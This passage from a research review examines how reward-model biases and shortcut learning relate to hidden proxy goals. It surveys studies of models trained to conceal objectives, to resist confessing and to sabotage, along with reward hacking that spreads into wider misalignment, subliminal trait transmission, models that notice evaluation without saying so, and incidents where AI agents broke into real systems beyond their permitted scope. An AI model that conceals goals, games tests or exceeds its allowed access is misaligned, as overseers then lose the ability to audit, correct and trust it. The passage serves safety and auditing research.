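Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of each gain. The targeted data made more difference on a second bias test, where it raised FsfairX-LLaMA3 from 62.6% to 70.4%, compared with 65.1% for the control.

Many other repairs start from a bias that has already been identified. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a reward model's final layer to reduce the effect of attributes such as length, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five features of style, including exclamation marks. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switches off ten sparse-autoencoder features that respond to Markdown formatting, such as bold text, headings and lists. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by 7.3 points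 on hard pairs, where the wrong answer had the better formatting, and lowered it by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where the right answer usually did. Tülu 3's reward model improved from 33.9% to 44.2% on the hard pairs, which is still worse than guessing.

Earlier attempts to correct a bias can also create the opposite one. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, trained on data selected to prevent this, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their method finds the direction in the model's internal state that separates wordy from concise answers and removes it. This reduced the length bias with little loss of accuracy. The method didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it weakened agreement with right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

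Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can push an assistant towards another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length, and its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither changed without the penalty. The loss of accuracy is large, but the rise in confidence is small, and shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact. As in the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, any shift from one bias to another came from the correction, not from a larger model.

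Researchers have proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a repair removed a bias or moved it, because the outcome depends on what the assistant writes after training. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough reported evidence to tell which had happened.

According to theory cited by Moya, Matlia and colleagues in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help either. They instead add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style, and label each answer the winner half the time. Making these pairs requires knowing which feature of style to change.

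Correcting unknown biases would require some other source of information. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum et al., 2025) proves that disagreement among annotators can provide it under certain assumptions. If one annotator favours long answers and another favours formal ones, whatever they have in common should be the real preference. The proof fails for any bias that every annotator shares, because nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it from a real preference. The paper's experiments focus on biases that are already known.

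## Undetected shortcuts and hidden proxy goals

The accidental habits in released assistants are mostly minor, such as a stock phrase or a needless refusal. More seriously, training could give a model an unintended aim in much the same way, and ordinary tests could fail to detect it, as they did with the word-overlap shortcut. Such an aim, called a proxy goal, produces the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but can produce different behaviour elsewhere.

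The standard example comes from a video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played well, dodging enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Its behaviour fitted the aim of going right better than the aim of getting the coin, even though the reward had been correct on every training level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which developers set a goal that is an imperfect stand-in for what they want.

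### The analogy with dataset bias

The argument assumes that several rules usually fit the training data about equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) formalize this as two settings of a network's parameters that can both score well on the training data but give different answers on new data. Which one training produces depends on what is easy for the network to learn and on chance, such as its random starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same problem in medical imaging, language processing and other fields, where models with equally good test scores behaved very differently in use.

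A shortcut and the intended rule often disagree on a few training examples, and those exceptions can be enough to keep a model from relying on the shortcut. Larger models seem to learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. Sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze game with a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the corner unless the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region during training.

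The best-supported premise is that test data drawn from the same source as the training data shares its correlations. RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large scored almost equally well on ordinary MNLI test pairs, although RoBERTa-base relied far more on word overlap. In CoinRun, the agent would have looked successful on any number of new levels as long as the coin stayed at the end of each one.

The premise that a more capable learner can use features its evaluators cannot name has less support. Better language models can detect fainter signs of authorship, and the largest version of Tülu 3 kept correlations that few people would think to test. But neither result shows that reliance on obscure features grows with size. The available detectors might not be able to show whether it does, because a weak learner can miss cues that only a large model can learn, and SURF needs its user to describe a failure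 in advance.

Good scores do not show which rule a model has learned. This follows from the premises about training data and tests, whether or not capable models use obscure features. Their use of obscure features would matter for the remedy, though, because evaluators know to build a test like HANS or move the coin only if they can name the rival rule.

### A shortcut that looks like a harmful preference

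In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on them. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, but it could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

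The models were tested on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about chance. After training on shuffled answers, it scored 67%. Some models still worked out the right number and then chose the wrong option. The table shows how often a judge model found this error.

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Trained on shuffled answers | Trained with the answer always A |
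|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% |

Mismatches between reasoning and answer were most common in the middle-sized models. The smallest model probably solved too few problems for mismatches to appear, while the largest two mostly avoided the shortcut. The exact rates are uncertain, because a simpler check that compared only the final numbers gave 19% for the 3B model instead of 66%. Larger size doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid the shortcut, since Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time. Its accuracy was 31%, compared with 82% after training on shuffled answers.

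Mishra and colleagues then asked a question with one harmful option and one that involved honest work, 50 times with the harmful option as A and 50 times with it as B. The 1.5B model trained on the biased data chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was A and never when it was B. Someone who saw only the first version could easily conclude that training had given the model a harmful preference, when it had learned to prefer the letter A. This was only one question, but it shows that a learned response to a cue can be mistaken for a bad goal.

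They also tried to repair the models with 200 more steps of training on shuffled answers. Some recovered on mathematics, but two of the 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. Testing a repair only on the training task can therefore make it look more complete than it is.

### When a cue amounts to an aim

The analogy's biggest weakness is that a classifier relying on a cue is not planning to achieve an aim. But Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires only that a model keep the abilities it needs for the intended task while behaving consistently with some other goal. The model doesn't have to plan, or even represent a goal internally. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's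 6?" They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

By that standard, BERT's behaviour on HANS arguably counts as well, because it followed the overlap rule almost perfectly and could do the intended task after some extra training. But we can explain this behaviour without assuming that BERT was trying to achieve anything.

Planning would make a wrong goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that predicts the results of its actions and then rates them. Better predictions should help if the system's mistakes come from bad predictions, but they could make matters worse if the ratings are wrong, because the system would pursue the wrong goal more competently. A classifier that relies on the word "nobody" will mislabel some sentences, but it can't seek out situations where the word appears.

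Simple agents can have something closer to preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then had them choose between pairs of objects. They gave every object a score for each agent, and in 90% of held-out pairs the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences outside training were therefore fairly consistent, although training had done nothing to make them so. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

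An agent's preferences were harder to predict. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both studies used toy mazes and small networks, and ranking objects consistently is not the same as planning.

Another objection is that more capable models may understand the intended goal better. Results from the larger Qwen models support this, as do those from the larger fine-tuned models that did better on HANS. But a model can understand a task and still act on a cue. Qwen2.5-3B often calculated the right answer before choosing A, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 denied sums that it could do.

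### Asking models about their objectives

Unlike BERT, an assistant can answer questions about itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tunes models to report hidden objectives, then tests them under pressure to conceal the objective or offer a decoy. But these tests put the objective in the prompt, where the model can read it, and a model may not have comparable access to something it learned in training. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that simple methods based on self-reports often had error rates too high for real audits. It also warns that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to have a hidden objective may be unable to introspect on that objective.

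Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. Anthropic (2026) trained a pair of language models to turn another model's internal states into text descriptions and back again, and used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier*, the method revealed that the model sometimes recognised it was being evaluated without saying so. Researchers had nothing comparable when they first studied BERT's shortcuts. However, the method produces many descriptions, and someone still has to decide which ones matter.

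### Audits of models with planted objectives

In the best-known audit for a concealed objective, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, so its hidden objective was based on accidental preferences in training data. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective, then had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model whose objective researchers had planted for the teams to find. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of the model for others to study, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

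Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended this approach to a much wider range of models in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version to resist confessing.

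The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows success rates averaged over all the models.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus another model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus another model that sets up samples of the user's next message | 53.2% |
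| Chat, plus transcripts from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Success depended heavily on the target's training. The average success rate across all tools was 51% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22% for those trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the hardest models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points. Real unintended goals might be even harder to find, because they would not come from a small, separate batch of training data devoted to one behaviour.

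The investigator also had trouble interpreting evidence about a model that wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Attribution methods have the same limitation.

Some audits may also fail because there is little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the *AuditBench* collection, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for comparison. Only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour when given suitable prompts, and the paper's auditing method worked on all seven.

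Audits do better when the model does not try to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

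The most striking evidence for features that evaluators cannot name comes from an experiment with lists of numbers. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026, first released in 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue random number sequences. They removed anything that was not in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

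They repeated this with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Even after they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, the student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. When the teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems instead, the student gave misaligned answers to about 8%, although they had filtered out wrong solutions and any that showed signs of misalignment.

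The effect appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Showing the numbers to a model in its prompt did not produce it. Cloud and colleagues proved that when a teacher and student start with the same weights, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs generally also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits, whatever the data are about.

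The effect is quite different from a dataset artifact. The word "nobody" predicts contradiction for any model trained on SNLI, but the numbers transmit the trait only to a student that resembles the teacher. The student also does not use the hidden signal to score better on a task, as a model with a shortcut would. The experiment shows that inspecting data can miss something that affects behaviour, but it does not show that more capable models find subtler shortcuts.

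The effect may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in open models it disappeared with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it was strongest when the number of added weights was moderate. It also depended on the system prompt. One group of Qwen students mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

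The title of their paper overstates the evidence, because they could not examine how OpenAI fine-tunes the GPT models that Cloud and colleagues mainly used. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier, and their proof doesn't depend on LoRA. Still, the fine-tuning method matters for much of the evidence here, since Mishra and colleagues' models and the *AuditBench* models were also trained with LoRA. In *PoisonForge*, models picked up planted biases far more often with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

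### From exploiting rewards to wider misbehaviour

A narrow habit is more worrying if it can lead to broader misbehavior. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when models trained on the company's own coding tasks learned to cheat the tests that scored their code, they went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes in the scoring. The models needed help to find the loopholes. The researchers either described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them, or first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described them.

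With the loopholes in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. In the four most misaligned of these runs, the overall rate of misaligned behaviour was 4% to 6%. With the documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat, and their overall rates were 6% to 13%. Most of the increase came from one evaluation about framing a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. The worst run is hard to interpret because a comparison model trained without the loopholes also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

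Golechha and colleagues concluded that cheating was consistent but wider misalignment was not. Some of the misalignment may have had other causes. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the rate of misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. In the version with prompts, the models earned reward by doing what they had been told not to do, so the reward also favoured disobedience.

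The scoring was wrong in these experiments, so they concern goal misspecification rather than a correct reward that fits several goals. They show that training on a narrow task can sometimes change behaviour well outside it, which a HANS score could not reveal. The results don't establish that an ordinary accidental correlation, such as the one between LaTeX and Python, would have the same effect.

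### Serious failures without a hidden goal

Recent incidents fit the warning about tests much better than they fit the idea of hidden goals. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

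A model that would stop on finding a real target and one that would carry on behave the same way in a properly isolated exercise. They differ only when the target might be real, as the two rules in CoinRun differ only when the coin moves. In a later simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

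Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned task. It attributed the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning that explained away inconvenient evidence. It also withdrew some of its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had relied too much on their written reasoning. OpenAI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

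The analogy is therefore a good reason to distrust a high score on any test where a model would behave the same way whether it had learned the intended rule or a different one. It does not show how likely a different rule is, or justify assuming that such a rule is a goal or that the model is concealing it. In the audits with known hidden objectives, researchers had built in both the objective and its concealment.

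One surprising failure is not enough to establish that a model has a particular goal. In CoinRun, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right. Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to tell these two goals apart, even though they controlled the position of every object in the game.
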